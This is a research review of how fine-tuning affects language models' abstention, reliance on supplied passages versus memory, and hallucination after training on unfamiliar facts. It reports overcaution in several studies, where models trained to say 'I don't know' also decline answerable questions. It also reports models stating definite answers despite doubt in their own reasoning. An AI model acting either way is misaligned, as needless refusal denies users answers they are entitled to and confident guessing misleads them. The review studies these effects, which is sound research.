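Li, Tang and Yang, in *Know the Unknown*, suggest that models struggle to admit gaps in their knowledge because instruction datasets emphasise giving answers. Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) similarly argue in *R-Tuning* that ordinary fine-tuning makes a model answer whether or not it knows the fact. (Separately, training on unknown facts can also cause wrong answers to other questions.) Their method, also called R-Tuning, first finds where the training data goes beyond what the model already knows, then trains the model to express uncertainty on the questions it got wrong.

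In *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues describe a common version of this approach, which replaces the answers to questions the model can't answer correctly with "I don't know". This can lead to over-refusal, where the model also declines questions it could have answered. For example, a model may be able to give one footballer's birthplace but not another's. Training pushes it to answer the first question and decline the second, even though the two look almost the same. If the model can't distinguish the questions it can answer from those it can't, training could still lower its loss by making it decline some share of all such questions.

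A high refusal rate is therefore poor evidence that a model knows its limits. *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* similarly criticizes simple refusal scores because they depend on how readily a model refuses in general.

### Fine-tuning for reasoning

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) collects 20 datasets with over 35,000 questions that a model should query or decline to answer. One user, for example, asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram but doesn't mention the dog's weight. The main score is recall, the share of these questions on which the model abstains. A small language model judged the responses, and its judgments matched human labels on 88% of a sample.

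Two models fine-tuned for step-by-step reasoning abstained 24% less often, on average, than the ordinary versions they started from. This figure is widely quoted, but it comes from only those two pairs of models, both now old, so it is weak evidence of how large the effect is today.

Kirichenko and colleagues found some independent support for the direction when they tested the copies of Tülu 3 that its developers released after each stage of training. Abstention generally rose during supervised fine-tuning and training on human preferences, then fell during reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Abstention on questions with a missing detail, like the one about the dog, instead dropped sharply during supervised fine-tuning, possibly because the training data contained few such questions.

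The reasoning models often expressed doubt in their written reasoning but still gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) looked for the same mismatch inside five reasoning models. The prompt explicitly allowed "I don't know", but the models declined only 17 to 54% of unanswerable maths problems. Yet a simple classifier trained on their internal activations could, in most cases, tell answerable from unanswerable problems with over 80% accuracy by the end of the reasoning.

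The classifier may have relied partly on traces of editing, which can remain because a language model produced the unanswerable problems by editing normal ones. The researchers also used the models' internal states to decide when to nudge them towards declining. For the weakest model, this raised abstention from 17% to 61%, while accuracy on answerable problems fell by only one point. At least some of the failure therefore comes from how the model uses internal signals that a problem is unanswerable, which training rewards can change.

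### Rewarding a model for declining

In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) trained four models with reinforcement learning on about 40,000 competition maths problems. A correct answer earned a reward of 1, and a wrong answer or "I don't know" earned 0. After training, the models declined at most 16% of the unanswerable questions in three test sets, and in most cases 0 or 1%.

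The researchers then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions and rewarded only "I don't know" as a response to them. After this training, the three larger models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, declined to answer between 70% and 99% of the unanswerable test questions. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, barely changed on maths, where it declined 1% and 4%.

The reward makes the larger models' behaviour easy to predict. Let $u$ be the probability that a problem is unanswerable and $p$ the probability that the model's answer would be correct. Declining earns $u$ on average and answering earns $p$, so it pays to decline only if

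$$u > p$$

If training contains no unanswerable problems, the chance $u$ that a problem is unanswerable is always zero, and guessing is never worse than declining. Adding unanswerable problems makes declining the better choice on some answerable ones too, so we should expect some loss of accuracy. For example, a model with a 5% chance of solving a hard problem should decline it if the chance that it is unanswerable is 10%. Accuracy fell by at most 5 points on four of the five maths tests and by between 3 and 10 points on the other, which has only 40 problems.

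Shi and colleagues also report that the skill transfers from maths to factual questions, such as where all aliens are located. One model went from declining 1% of these questions to declining 94%. But all the factual questions in that test were unanswerable, and the only answerable questions tested were about maths, so a model that had learned to decline anything that wasn't a maths problem would get the same results.

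*Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) uses a reward that discourages needless refusals. On an answerable question, a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one 0 and "I don't know" −1. On an unanswerable question, declining earns 0.3, plus 0.7 if the model correctly explains what is missing. If $u$ is the probability that the question is unanswerable and $p$ is the probability that the model's answer would be correct, declining earns at most $u - (1-u)$ on average. This beats answering only if $u$ is greater than $(1+p)/2$, so the question must be more likely unanswerable than not.

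They trained a 3-billion-parameter model, first on 4,600 written examples and then with this reward, using about 30% unanswerable questions. The table compares the resulting model with several alternatives on the main test.

| Model | Answerable: correct | Answerable: declined | Unanswerable: declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 48.8% | 18.8% | 9.4% |
| Original model, five examples in the prompt | 50.4% | 23.2% | 59.2% |
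| Trained without unanswerable questions | 67.5% | 0.5% | 4.4% |
| Trained without the penalty for needless refusals | 46.1% | 36.2% | 82.4% |
| Abstain-R1 | 57.2% | 20.4% | 68.1% |

Abstain-R1 preserves the original model's performance on answerable questions, as Liang and colleagues say, but its accuracy on them is 10 points lower than that of the model trained without unanswerable questions. It declines an additional 20% or so of the answerable questions, and judging by the figures, roughly half of these extra refusals replaced correct answers and half replaced wrong ones. Declining at random would have replaced about two correct answers for every wrong one, so the model is only somewhat selective about which questions it declines.

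In the second row, five solved examples in the prompt, only one of them unanswerable, raised refusals of unanswerable questions from 9% to 59% without any training. The model could already decline, and much of what it needed was a sign that declining was acceptable. Training improved accuracy and reduced needless refusals compared with prompting, and it helped the model explain what was missing.

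The main test draws mostly on the same tasks as the written training examples. Liang and colleagues also tested the model on Abstain-QA, a benchmark they kept out of training. There, the model declined 40% of unanswerable questions, up from 30%, and its needless refusals barely changed. This gain is smaller than the one on the main test, but it is better evidence of transfer than the question about aliens because Abstain-QA includes both answerable and unanswerable questions.

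### Tracing abstention to training examples

A large fine-tuning dataset contains many examples that might teach a model to answer or to decline, most of them not labelled as such. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, tried to find them among 64,000 examples from the data used to fine-tune Tülu 3. They used influence functions, which estimate how a trained model would change if one example counted slightly more:

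$$I(z) = -\nabla f(\theta)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z, \theta)$$

Here $f$ measures how probable suitable abstentions are under the model on 300 questions it should decline, $L(z,\theta)$ is the loss on training example $z$, and $H$ describes the curvature of the overall training loss. A positive score predicts that giving the example more weight would make abstention more likely.

One high-scoring example is a request for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland, which the response declines because she is fictional. A low-scoring one is a question about whether two pieces of music are similar "or not something you know", answered with a confident comparison. The researchers took the 1,600 examples at each end of the ranking (2.5% of the data), changed one set at a time, and retrained four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters.

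Retraining without the examples, or with their weight doubled, had weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes opposite to those predicted. Influence functions estimate the effect of a tiny change, and deleting 1,600 examples is a large one. Still, if these examples were the main source of a model's abstention, deleting them should have reduced it. The influence ranking is therefore weak evidence of where the abstention came from.

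Rewriting the responses worked much better. Keeping the questions but replacing the responses with abstentions made the models abstain more, while replacing the responses with compliant ones made the models abstain less. The table shows the results of adding abstentions for the largest model.

| Rewritten examples | Unanswerable questions declined | Share of refusals that were right | Right choice between answering and declining |
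|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 77.0% | 70.1% |
| 1,600 random | 50.2% | 72.7% | 69.5% |
| 1,600 highest-scoring | 59.7% | 70.7% | 70.2% |
| 1,600 lowest-scoring | 63.3% | 67.7% | 70.0% |

Choosing the examples by influence clearly mattered, since rewriting random ones had much less effect. But the last column hardly changes. The figures in the bottom row imply that needless refusals roughly doubled, from about 11% to 24% of answerable questions. Luo and colleagues describe this as a minor drawback and point out that F1 improved, but F1 doesn't count the cases where the model was right to answer rather than decline. The rewritten examples seem to have made the model more likely to decline without making it much better at telling which questions to decline.

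The effect was strongest for questions with no known answer and questions based on a false premise, the two kinds that made up most of the 300 questions used for the ranking. For questions whose context lacked a necessary detail, rewriting the selected examples often had less effect than rewriting random ones.

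## When does a model trained with passages answer from memory instead?

Suppose a model is trained on the question "What is the capital of France?" with a passage that contains the answer, Paris. The model can copy "Paris" from the passage or recall it from pre-training, and the loss is the same either way. The two methods give different answers only when the passage contradicts what the model has stored, which researchers call a knowledge conflict. In ordinary training data, this happens mainly when the model's memory is wrong or out of date.

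### Test questions that repeat the training data

Models can also memorize answers during fine-tuning, and this may raise their scores on an ordinary test. Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel (2020), in *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets*, examined three datasets in their open-domain form, in which a system gets only the question and must find its own passages or answer from memory. In Natural Questions, 63.6% of test questions had an answer that also appeared in the training set, and 32.5% of a sample of 1,000 test questions reworded a training question. The figures were 71.7% and 33.6% for TriviaQA, and 57.9% and 27.5% for WebQuestions, a smaller set of search queries.

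Most of the repeated questions were easy to recognize. For example, the test set asks "who played pink in pink floyd the wall" and the training set asks "who played pink in the movie the wall". Of 100 such pairs, 81 differed by only one or two words.

The table shows exact-match scores on Natural Questions.

| System | Question repeated | Only the answer repeated | Neither repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
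| Fusion-in-Decoder, which reads 100 retrieved passages | 71.3 | 48.3 | 34.5 |
| T5 with 11 billion parameters, closed-book | 77.2 | 22.2 | 9.4 |
| BART, a smaller closed-book model | 67.6 | 10.2 | 0.8 |
| Copying the answer of the most similar training question | 69.4 | 7.0 | 0.0 |

BART did no better overall (26.5) than the copying rule (26.7), and it almost never found an answer it hadn't seen in training. The system with passages also did much worse on new questions, though its score fell less. Memorization may not explain the whole drop, because Lewis and colleagues expect common answers, such as countries and famous people, to be rarer among the questions with new answers.

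### Replacing the answer in the passage

In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) tested whether models answer from the passage or from memory by changing the answer in the passage. One passage says that the United States declared war on Germany in April 1917. They replaced "Germany" with "Taiwan" and asked, "Who did US fight in world war 1?" A model that still answers "Germany" instead of "Taiwan" has relied on memory rather than the passage.

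They counted only questions that the model had answered correctly before the swap. If $p_o$ is the share of these on which it still gives the old answer, and $p_s$ the share on which it gives the substitute, the memorization ratio is

$$M_R = \frac{p_o}{p_o + p_s}$$

Suppose a model got 200 questions right before the swap. Afterwards it gives the old name for 40, the new name for 120 and something else for 40. Its ratio is 40/(40 + 120) = 0.25. A model with 10 old names, 30 new ones and 160 other answers would also get 0.25, although it gave neither name four times as often. Such answers were common. Extractive models, which can only copy from the passage, had ratios near zero but still chose a wrong answer other than the old name at least 15% of the time.

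For T5 models, which write their answers freely, the ratio rose with size. On questions whose answers had appeared in training, it rose from under 15% at 60 million parameters to at least 50% at 11 billion. One likely reason is that larger models store more facts, so recall works more often during training.

Models also relied more on memory when Longpre and colleagues trained them on passages that a search system had ranked lower. Such passages contain the answer less often, but the reference answer stays the same. When the passage doesn't help, a model can lower its loss only by recalling or memorizing the answer.

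Li, Rawat and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models with Controllable Working Memory*, found the same effect when they cleaned up the training data. They first trained a 62-billion-parameter PaLM model to give the reference answer whether or not the passage supported it. The model then followed altered passages only 15% of the time. In a cleaner version, they used the reference answer as the target only when the passage passed a filter that checked for this support, and otherwise used the model's own earlier answer. This raised the figure to 33%.

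Leaving TriviaQA out of training raised it further, to 52%. TriviaQA may have taught the model to answer from memory, since its makers found that 20 to 25% of the passages they sampled didn't establish the answer. But the altered test passages also came from TriviaQA, so a model trained on it may instead have remembered more of the relevant facts.

### Training on altered passages

Altered passages should distinguish reading from recall if ordinary ones don't. Longpre and colleagues added altered passages to the Natural Questions training set, making it 25% larger. The table shows the ratio on altered passages and the exact-match score on ordinary ones, before and after this change.

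| Test questions | Memorization ratio | Exact match, ordinary passages |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, training set | 29.5% → 2.6% | 70.9 → 64.9 |
| Natural Questions, new questions with familiar answers | 27.1% → 1.9% | 62.7 → 64.2 |
| Natural Questions, new questions with new answers | 1.5% → 0.0% | 32.9 → 40.0 |
| NewsQA | 9.3% → 0.6% | 21.4 → 25.8 |

The largest gain in exact match, 7.1 points, came where the ratio was already close to zero. The ratio excludes questions that the model got wrong before the swap, including any it answered wrongly from memory. The gain may have come from those questions. The altered passages may instead have helped because they all contained the answer, unlike many of the original ones. Adding unaltered passages that contain the answer would be a useful comparison.

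Li and colleagues tested whether their models had learned the false facts by asking them the training questions without passages. The 62-billion-parameter PaLM gave the false answer 1.3% of the time, compared with 1.4% before training. The largest increase among five models was 1.1 percentage points.

In *DisentQA*, Neeman, Aharoni and colleagues (2022) trained one model to give two answers to each question, one from the passage and one from memory. They paired each question with up to four kinds of passage. For "What country shares borders with both Belarus and Romania?", the memory answer is always "Ukraine". The passage answer is "Ukraine" with the real passage, "Brazil" with an altered one, and "unanswerable" with an empty or unrelated one.

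| Training passages | Passage answer correct, altered passages | Both answers identical, altered passages | Passage answer "unanswerable", unrelated passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real and altered | 76.9% | 92.5% | not trained to decline |
| Real, empty and unrelated | 64.6% | 99.7% | 35.6% |
| All four kinds | 84.9% | 18.5% | 99.5% |

An ordinary model that gives one answer scored 66.8% on the altered passages. Only the model trained on all four kinds of examples usually gave two different answers when the passage contradicted its memory.

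Even this separation was incomplete. Answers from memory shouldn't depend on the passage, but the model's were correct 31.1% of the time with an empty passage and 44.7% with an altered one, probably because the rest of the altered passage contained hints. With empty passages, accuracy fell to 7.4% on questions whose answers hadn't appeared in the fine-tuning data, so much of this memory seems to come from fine-tuning.

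### Reliance on the passage rises, then falls

Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2024) found in *Context-Parametric Inversion* that instruction tuning, which trains a model on many kinds of requests and responses, first makes the model more likely to use the text a user supplies, then less likely. As they fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on the instruction dataset TULU, the share of answers that followed passages contradicting the model's memory rose from 30% to 60%, then fell to about 35%. Scores on ordinary benchmarks, including SQuAD, kept rising long after that share began to fall. The pattern also appeared with two other models and two other instruction datasets.

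Their explanation depends on two kinds of training example. One passage says that Emmy loved playing the violin, and the question asks what instrument Emmy played. The model can't know this without the passage. Another passage gives the same fact about Einstein, which the model may already know. In a simplified one-layer model, the score for an answer $a$ is roughly

$$\text{score}(a) = \sigma_c\, v_c(a) + \sigma_s\, v_s(a)$$

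where $\sigma_c$ and $\sigma_s$ are the weights on the passage and on the person's name, and $v_c(a)$ and $v_s(a)$ measure how strongly each points to $a$. The weights compete for a fixed total. Emmy's name gives no clue to the instrument, so more weight on the passage helps. Einstein's name may point to "violin" more strongly than the passage does, so more weight on the name helps.

Suppose the model initially gives the right answer a probability of 0.05 in the Emmy example and 0.6 in the Einstein example. The losses are 3.00 and 0.51, so training mostly increases the weight on the passage. Once the probabilities reach 0.95 and 0.8, the losses are 0.05 and 0.22, so the Einstein example now has more influence and pushes the weight back towards the name.

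The proof covers only two steps of training in this small model, so the experiments on real models are better evidence. Goyal and colleagues first tested two simpler explanations on another instruction dataset, Alpaca. When they removed examples that mentioned countries or capitals, reliance on passages about capitals still fell. It also fell when they kept only the roughly 30% of examples that came with a supplied text.

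They then removed the 25% of examples whose answers the model could predict best without the supplied text. Reliance on the text then barely fell, and the same filter prevented the fall on SQuAD. These results support their explanation well, though removing a random 25% would show how much of the effect comes from having less data.

Adding altered passages worked less well here than in Longpre and colleagues' experiment. With one altered passage added for every ten Alpaca examples, the model followed altered biographies more often but got no better at following instructions to change a famous saying, such as ending "Absence makes the heart grow" with "heavy". Its accuracy on SQuAD fell from 76% to 62%. A model that had only learned to follow the passage should do well on SQuAD, so this one may have learned to avoid answers that matched its memory.

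In *Better Answers, Weaker Evidence Control*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem with on-policy distillation, a training method in which a small model writes answers and learns to match the word probabilities that a larger model assigns to the same text. They used it to train a 4-billion-parameter model to answer questions about scientific papers, then edited one fact in each test paper so that the right answer changed. The last column counts only questions that the model got right on the original paper.

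| Training | Correct, original papers | Correct, edited papers | Kept the old answer after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.0% | 44.5% | 20.1% |
| Supervised, answers only | 50.2% | 43.8% | 23.7% |
| Distillation | 52.4% | 39.2% | 35.8% |
| Distillation with paired papers | 51.9% | 42.7% | 25.9% |
| Distillation, with the key words shown to the larger model | 60.6% | 52.6% | 14.8% |

Distillation made the model keep the old answer more often. The increase was about 5 points where the model had favoured that answer least before training, and about 20 points where it had favoured it most. This fits the idea that training strengthens recall where recall already works. Pairing each question with two versions of the paper that support different answers reversed much of this increase. Showing the larger model which words determined the answer worked better still, but somebody has to mark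 those words in every training paper.

### Following a false passage

A model that answers "Taiwan" passes Longpre and colleagues' test, but it misleads anyone who wants to know whom the United States fought. Relying less on a passage can be an improvement when the passage is false. *Rewired or Gated?* (2026) reports that instruction-tuned models rejected short, unsupported false statements more often than the models they started from. When the falsehood came in a coherent passage, both kinds of model followed it 88 to 100% of the time. Tests that swap only a name may therefore overstate how often models would reject a fluent false article.

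Training with useful documents can also make a model too dependent on them. In *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch*, Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3 models on exam questions, each with eight documents, and varied how many of the documents came from the question's field. Models trained with more documents from that field did better when the test documents supported the right answer, but worse when there were no documents or the documents supported a wrong answer.

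This seems to contradict Goyal and colleagues, who found that training with some passages makes a model rely less on the text. The results may differ because passages that repeat facts the model can already recall reinforce answering from memory, while passages that supply new information make recall unnecessary.

Current models still follow false text fairly often. In *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization*, Sun, Chow and colleagues (2026) added a short misleading text, such as a search result or a lecture note, to questions that models had answered correctly. GPT-5.5 changed to a wrong answer on 10.5% of them and Claude Opus 4.8 on 12.0%. They also trained Llama 3.2 3B to prefer correct responses over misled ones, using either only questions with misleading texts or an equal mix of questions with misleading, correct, irrelevant and no added text.

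| Training of Llama 3.2 3B | No added text | Correct text | Misleading text |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.5% | 78.5% | 54.4% |
| Misleading texts only | 70.9% | 56.4% | 63.3% |
| Equal mix | 72.0% | 80.0% | 63.1% |

After the model was trained only on misleading texts, a correct text lowered its accuracy by 14.5 points. It had apparently learned to avoid whatever answer the text suggested, rather than ignore the text. Qwen3-4B didn't do this after the same training. With the equal mix, a correct text still raised accuracy by 8 points, and the harm from a misleading text fell from 15.1 points to 8.9. Training on this mix was more selective than the consistency training that Gupta and colleagues tested, which weakened the effect of correct and wrong suggestions about equally.

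The training questions were mainly ones the model could already answer without the passage, so it may have learned to answer from memory when it could. Answering from memory wouldn't help with facts the model never learned or facts that have changed since pre-training, and those are the cases where it most needs the passage.

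## What happens when a model is fine-tuned on answers it does not know?

When a model is fine-tuned on a closed-book question whose answer it already stores, it gets practice at recalling facts. If it doesn't store the answer, it has to memorize it, and the example rewards it for stating something it has no basis for. Several researchers had suspected that training on unfamiliar answers teaches models to make things up. Gekhman and colleagues tested this by varying how many of the training facts were new to the model.

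### Finding out what a model knows

The researchers used PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model that hadn't yet been fine-tuned, and questions from EntityQuestions. They asked the model each question with ten different prompts, each containing four example questions of the same type with their answers. For each prompt, they recorded one answer generated by always picking the most likely next word and 16 answers sampled with some randomness. They used the resulting 170 answers to sort each fact into one of four categories.

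| Category | Most likely answers | Sampled answers | Example | Share of facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | Always right | Not needed | "Who founded Science of Mind?" The model always says Ernest Holmes. | 24% |
| Maybe known | Sometimes right | Not needed | "What is the capital of Toledo District?" It says Punta Gorda with some prompts and Belmopan with others. | 23% |
| Weakly known | Never right | Sometimes right | "What kind of work does Scott McGrew do?" Its most likely answers include film director and actor, but "journalist" turns up among the samples. | 17% |
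| Unknown | Never right | Never right | "Where is Benedict located?" It names several states but never Hubbard County. | 36% |

A model may still have some trace of a fact labeled "unknown". If it gives the right answer in 1% of samples, there is a 20% chance that none of the 160 samples contains it. The researchers also found that, of 100 answers that exact match had rejected, 10 were paraphrases of the correct answer or differed from it only in their level of detail. Still, the label seems mostly accurate, because no fine-tuned model in their comparison of the categories got more than 3.2% of the unknown test questions right.

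### Mixing known and unknown facts

Every training set had 6,142 questions from the same 12 relations, and only the share of unknown facts varied. The models trained for 50 passes through the data, by which point they answered every training question correctly. The researchers also recorded each model's score at the early-stopping point, the pass where it did best on a separate development set, usually between the fifth and the tenth.

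The models learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. At the early stopping point, they had learned most of the known facts but only a few of the unknown ones. This is partly expected, because a model starts out giving the answer to an unknown question a low probability, which training has to raise further.

To see whether the unknown facts were harmful or just useless, Gekhman and colleagues removed them and trained on what was left. With early stopping, removing them made almost no difference, so they had neither helped nor hurt. After 50 passes, the models trained with unknown facts did worse than those trained without them, and the gap grew with the share of unknown facts. Long training barely lowered the score when all the facts were known, so it doesn't explain the drop by itself.

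They then fitted a formula to the test scores after each pass:

$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{|D|} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{|D|}$$

Here $|D|$ is the number of training examples, and $N_{\text{known}}$ and $N_{\text{unknown}}$ count the known and unknown examples that the model has learned to answer. If half the training examples are known and half are unknown, the formula predicts 36.9 + 3.65, or about 40.6%, when the model has learned only the known half. Once it has learned the unknown half too, the prediction falls by 4.15 points to 36.4%.

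The model trained on this set scored 43.0% with early stopping and 38.8% after 50 passes. Both scores are higher than the formula predicts, but the 4.2-point drop between them is almost exactly the predicted size. The model lost about 440 correct answers on the 10,481-question test while memorizing some 3,000 new facts. The test covers only a small part of what the model had stored, so the full loss could be much larger.

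Performance also dropped on seven relations that were absent from training, by at most about 6 points, compared with 14 on the trained relations. Training a model on the locations of unfamiliar places can therefore make it worse at saying who founded a company.

Gekhman and colleagues use "hallucinations" to mean wrong answers to questions the model could answer before fine-tuning. The definition covers both facts the model has lost and facts it still stores but no longer produces. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, a later study, attributes these hallucinations mainly to interference between similar facts.

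Another version of the half-and-half set replaced the unknown answers with "I don't know". With early stopping, the model trained on this version answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. Correct answers fell from 43% of all questions to 36%, but wrong answers fell from 57% to 22%. Training for 50 passes left accuracy on the answered questions unchanged.

### The best-known facts are not the best training data

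The researchers also trained models on one category at a time, with the same number of questions from each relation. The table gives accuracy with early stopping, then after 50 passes. The last row uses the four categories in their natural proportions.

| Training facts | All test questions | Highly known test questions | Maybe known test questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 40.5% → 40.0% | 98.7% → 98.4% | 60.1% → 58.8% |
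| Maybe known | 43.6% → 43.2% | 98.4% → 97.5% | 69.9% → 68.2% |
| Weakly known | 39.2% → 35.4% | 95.0% → 73.5% | 59.2% → 55.8% |
| Unknown | 37.5% → 25.8% | 95.6% → 55.8% | 52.9% → 36.6% |
| Natural mixture | 43.5% → 41.8% | 98.0% → 95.5% | 67.6% → 61.7% |

Before fine-tuning, the model answered all 2,464 highly known test questions correctly with every prompt. After 50 passes of fine-tuning on unknown facts alone, it got about 1,090 of them wrong. Fine-tuning on weakly known facts caused similar but smaller damage.

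Training on maybe known facts gave the best results of any single category, and most of its advantage over training on highly known facts came from maybe known test questions. Gekhman and colleagues conclude that a model needs maybe known examples in training to do well on them in the test. This may be because the model already gives the answer to a highly known question a high probability, so the loss is low and training changes little beyond the format of the answer. On the Toledo District question, the model gives some probability to both "Punta Gorda" and "Belmopan", and training raises the probability of the right one. None of the test facts appeared in the training data, so the model must have learned something about choosing between stored answers that applies to other facts.

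Even fine-tuning on maybe known facts has side effects. Li, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Gradual Learning*, fine-tuned two models on maybe known facts only and then reclassified all the facts. In Qwen2-7B, 31% of the weakly known facts and 3% of the unknown ones moved up to maybe known or highly known, although none of these facts was in the training data. But 21% of the highly known facts moved down. The corresponding figures for LLaMA3-8B were 43%, 8% and 14%.

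Li and colleagues suggest that a model may infer new facts from those it is trained on. It may also just have become better at producing answers it already stored. Some of the change is noise, because facts at either end of a scale tend to land nearer the middle when measured again. The researchers retested a model without fine-tuning it and concluded that chance explained only part of the change.

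### Longer answers

A chatbot's answer usually contains many facts, some known to the model and some not. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen 3 4B on such answers. They used another language model to split each answer into single claims and write five questions about each claim. They counted a claim as known if Qwen's answers supported it on at least two of the questions and contradicted it on no more than two.

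They then made three versions of the same 2,079 training examples. All of the factual claims in the answers were known in one version, half in another and none in the third. Each version included 302 refusals. The table shows how the resulting models described 500 people. The numbers of unsupported claims follow from the other figures.

| Known claims in training | People the model declined to describe | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Share supported |
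|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 2,679 | about 2,490 | 51.8% |
| 50% | 13 | 4,268 | about 6,540 | 39.5% |
| 0% | 4 | 3,680 | about 5,730 | 39.1% |

Becker and colleagues say this reproduces Gekhman and colleagues' effect, but the two measurements differ slightly. Gekhman and colleagues counted known facts that a model could no longer state, while much of the difference here comes from how often the model made claims beyond what it knew. The effect also isn't linear, since a training set with half unknown claims was about as bad as one with only unknown claims.

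The pattern of refusals may explain this. All three versions contained the same number of refusals, but only the first consistently trained the model to answer when it knew the facts and decline when it didn't. The other two also trained it to state facts it didn't know.

### How many examples are enough?

If fine-tuning mostly teaches a model to produce facts it already stores, a few examples might be enough. Ye, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *60 Data Points are Sufficient to Fine-Tune LLMs for Question-Answering*, tested this on four models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, also using EntityQuestions. They measured memory by having the original model complete sentences such as "Painblanc is located in". They wrote 21 wordings for each type of fact and sampled ten completions of each:

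$$R = \frac{1}{21 \times 10}\sum_{i=1}^{21}\sum_{j=1}^{10} \mathbb{1}[\text{completion } j \text{ of wording } i \text{ contains the answer}]$$

If 84 of the 210 completions contain the answer, $R$ is 0.4. The researchers sorted the facts by $R$ into five levels: zero, up to 0.25, up to 0.5, up to 0.75, and above 0.75. They trained each model on facts from one level at a time, with one pass through the data.

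Most of the models scored at or near their best after training on only 60 examples, which is four parameter updates at a batch size of 16. Training on 960 examples or more brought no significant gain and often lowered the score.

The choice of facts still mattered. The table shows accuracy on the best-remembered test questions ($R$ above 0.75) after training on 60 examples. The last column gives the training level with the best overall score.

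| Model | Trained on facts it never recalled | Trained on its best-remembered facts | Best training level overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 77.6% | 86.8% | up to 0.25 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 67.0% | 88.7% | 0.5 to 0.75 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 80.4% | 91.5% | 0.5 to 0.75 |
| Qwen-2-7B | 72.7% | 96.0% | 0.5 to 0.75 |

Training on facts the model never recalled made it worse at stating facts it remembered well. Four updates are probably too few to memorize 60 facts, so this may not be the damage Gekhman and colleagues found late in training. A model may instead learn less about how to answer from examples whose answers it can't recall. The results also depended on which 60 facts the researchers drew. The 67.0% for LLaMA-2-13B has a standard deviation of 14 points over five draws.

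Models store different facts, so the same dataset can be mostly familiar to one model and mostly unfamiliar to another. Ye and colleagues showed this by training three models on the same 60 examples. LLaMA-3-8B came within 1.4 points of its best score, while LLaMA-2-7B and Qwen-2-7B fell 14.3 and 13.4 points short of theirs. How well a model already remembers the facts can't fully explain these gaps, because LLaMA-2-7B and Qwen-2-7B scored lower after training on this mixed set than after training on facts from any single memory level, including facts they never recalled.

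### More data, or more unfamiliar data?

In *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge*, Ye, Yang and colleagues (2025) extended the experiment to five LLaMA models with up to 70 billion parameters. They report that this time the models did best with 240 training examples and up to 14% worse with 1,920.

That figure seems to compare 1,920 facts that LLaMA-3-8B never recalled with 240 that it recalled a quarter to half of the time. When both training sets contained never-recalled facts, the drop was 8.9 points. Another of the paper's comparisons shows a loss of 0.5 points for facts recalled a quarter to half of the time and a gain of 1.3 points for the best-remembered facts. Up to 1,920 examples, then, more data hurt mainly when the model didn't know the facts. But training on all the available facts, at least several thousand per recall level, gave close to the worst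 results at every level.

Each model went through its data once, so a larger dataset also meant more updates. With batches of eight, 240 examples give 30 updates and 1,920 give 240. Training on the same 240 examples eight times would show whether the number of facts or the number of updates matters.

The overall score in both studies is an average that gives the five memory levels equal weight, regardless of how many questions each contains. In the LLaMA-3-8B test set, 3,664 questions had an $R$ of up to 0.25 and 915 had an $R$ above 0.75. The table shows how the ranking after training on 1,920 examples changes if every question counts equally instead.

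| $R$ of the training facts | Average of the five levels | Every question equal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45.5% | 31.4% |
| up to 0.25 | 52.7% | 42.2% |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | 57.5% | 44.4% |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 55.2% | 40.3% |
| above 0.75 | 53.9% | 38.7% |

Barely remembered facts move from fourth place to second. Facts in the 0.25 to 0.5 range rank first either way, which fits Gekhman and colleagues' result for "maybe known" facts.

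To see how training changed the models, the researchers compared each fine-tuned model's probabilities for the first word of an answer with the original model's. They used Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart:

$$\text{KL}(p \,\|\, p') = \sum_i p_i \log\frac{p_i}{p'_i}$$

If the original model gives two candidate words probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and fine-tuning changes them to 0.5 and 0.5, the divergence is 0.51. On the best-remembered test questions, the divergence fell as the number of training examples grew from 60 to 240. It then rose with more examples, most sharply when the model was trained on facts it had rarely or never recalled. Accuracy fell as the divergence rose.

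They also reset the parameters that had changed most during fine-tuning to their original values. After training on 1,920 facts the model had never recalled, resetting 20% of the parameters undid about 92% of the total change, yet raised accuracy from 45.0% to 54.8%. After training on the best-remembered facts, the gain was only 3.4 points. Accuracy on the training questions also improved, which means many of the changes weren't helping the model fit its training data.

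The researchers conclude that up to 90% of the parameter changes made by fine-tuning were unnecessary, but the size of a change does not reliably show how important it is. Resetting 60% of the parameters to their original values cut accuracy to between 0.5% and 4%, far below what the facts stored in the original model would allow. A mixture of old and new parameters can evidently stop working even if the facts are still stored.

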